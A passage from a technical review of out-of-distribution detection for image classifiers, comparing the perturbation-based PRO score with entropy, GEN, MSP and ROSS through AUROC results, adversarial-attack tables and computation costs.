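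Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with entropy in one standard and four robust CIFAR-100 models. PRO raised AUROC by 3.4 to 7.0 points on SVHN and lowered it by 0.2 to 4.2 points on MNIST. Changes on the two near-OOD sets ranged from −0.1 to +1.2 points. The standard model gained 6.0 points on SVHN, which was more than two of the four robust models gained, so this improvement doesn't depend on robust training.

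Why detection gets worse on the digits is unclear. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, suggest that some very different images get stable scores because the network is insensitive to them. If so, PRO would lower the scores of some familiar photographs more than those of digits. This would be a particular problem for adversarially trained networks, since several that Ledda and colleagues tested already detected MNIST poorly.

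### More classes and other scores

Chen and colleagues report that PRO barely changed how well entropy detected OOD images on ImageNet. For the standard model, AUROC rose from 77.4 to 77.7 on near-OOD images and fell from 88.0 to 87.9 on far-OOD ones. The changes were equally small with AugMix training. They also found that the same perturbation shifted confidence on familiar images more in models with more classes, which weakens the contrast with unfamiliar images that PRO relies on. Adversarial training might reduce that shift, but they didn't test this.

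PRO's effect on GEN and temperature-scaled MSP varied by model. On the standard ImageNet model, PRO lowered near-OOD AUROC by 0.2 points for GEN and 0.6 for temperature-scaled MSP. On a model trained with PixMix, another form of data augmentation, it raised near-OOD AUROC by 0.4 points for GEN and 0.8 for temperature-scaled MSP. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the extra settings, which make the result depend more on the images used to choose those settings.

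### Random changes instead of gradient steps

Other detectors measure stability without following a gradient. Kalita and Singh combined the share of mildly altered copies of an image that keep its predicted label with the average change in confidence. Over 42 runs of standard CIFAR-10 networks, this score had an AUROC of 0.841 on SVHN and 0.844 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.890 and 0.853 for MSP. A version that used only added noise reached 0.910 on SVHN but 0.846 on CIFAR-100. As with PRO, perturbation helped more on SVHN than on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD dataset.

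Stoica and colleagues developed ROSS, which takes the median score of 25 noisy copies of an image and adds a bonus if the score is both high and stable. They also tried instability alone, measured by how much GEN varied between copies. Its average AUROC was 70.5% for CIFAR-10 networks, but only 34.4% for CIFAR-100 networks and 38.4% for an ImageNet network. For the last two, scores tended to be more stable for OOD images than for familiar ones. One likely reason is that a score already near its minimum can't fall much further. PRO is less exposed to this problem because it still outputs a confidence level, which stays low for such images.

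### PRO under attack

Stoica and colleagues attacked standard CIFAR-10 networks by either lowering the scores of familiar images or raising those of OOD images. The table gives average AUROC in percent. The unattacked values for GEN and PRO come from Chen and colleagues, who used the same benchmark networks.

| Attack | GEN | PRO with GEN | ROSS with GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 91.8 | 84.7 |
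| Familiar images, 2/255 | 72.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| OOD images, 2/255 | 56.9 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Familiar images, 8/255 | 26.0 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| OOD images, 8/255 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 54.3 |

PRO helped against both weak attacks, but gave little protection when a strong attack made OOD images look in-distribution. Its search covers too small an area to undo a change of 8/255. ROSS was much more robust, but scored 5.6 points lower than GEN on unattacked images. For CIFAR-100 networks under attacks of 4/255, PRO raised or lowered GEN's AUROC by less than a point.

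These attacks followed the gradient of the plain score, not of PRO, so an attacker who knew about PRO might do more damage. An adversarially trained network would be harder to attack, but Stoica and colleagues didn't test PRO on one.

### Extra computation

PRO needs K + 1 forward passes and K gradient calculations per image. Chen and colleagues capped K at seven to limit computation, which still allows up to eight forward passes and seven gradients. Each step depends on the one before, so a graphics processor can't run the steps for one image in parallel. ROSS needs 25 forward passes but no gradients, and can process the noisy copies together. On one graphics card, Stoica and colleagues measured 11.4 milliseconds per image with ROSS and 9.6 with plain MSP. The CIFAR-10 settings for PRO with entropy use a single step, which takes two forward passes and one gradient, so PRO doesn't have to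 take much computation on small images.
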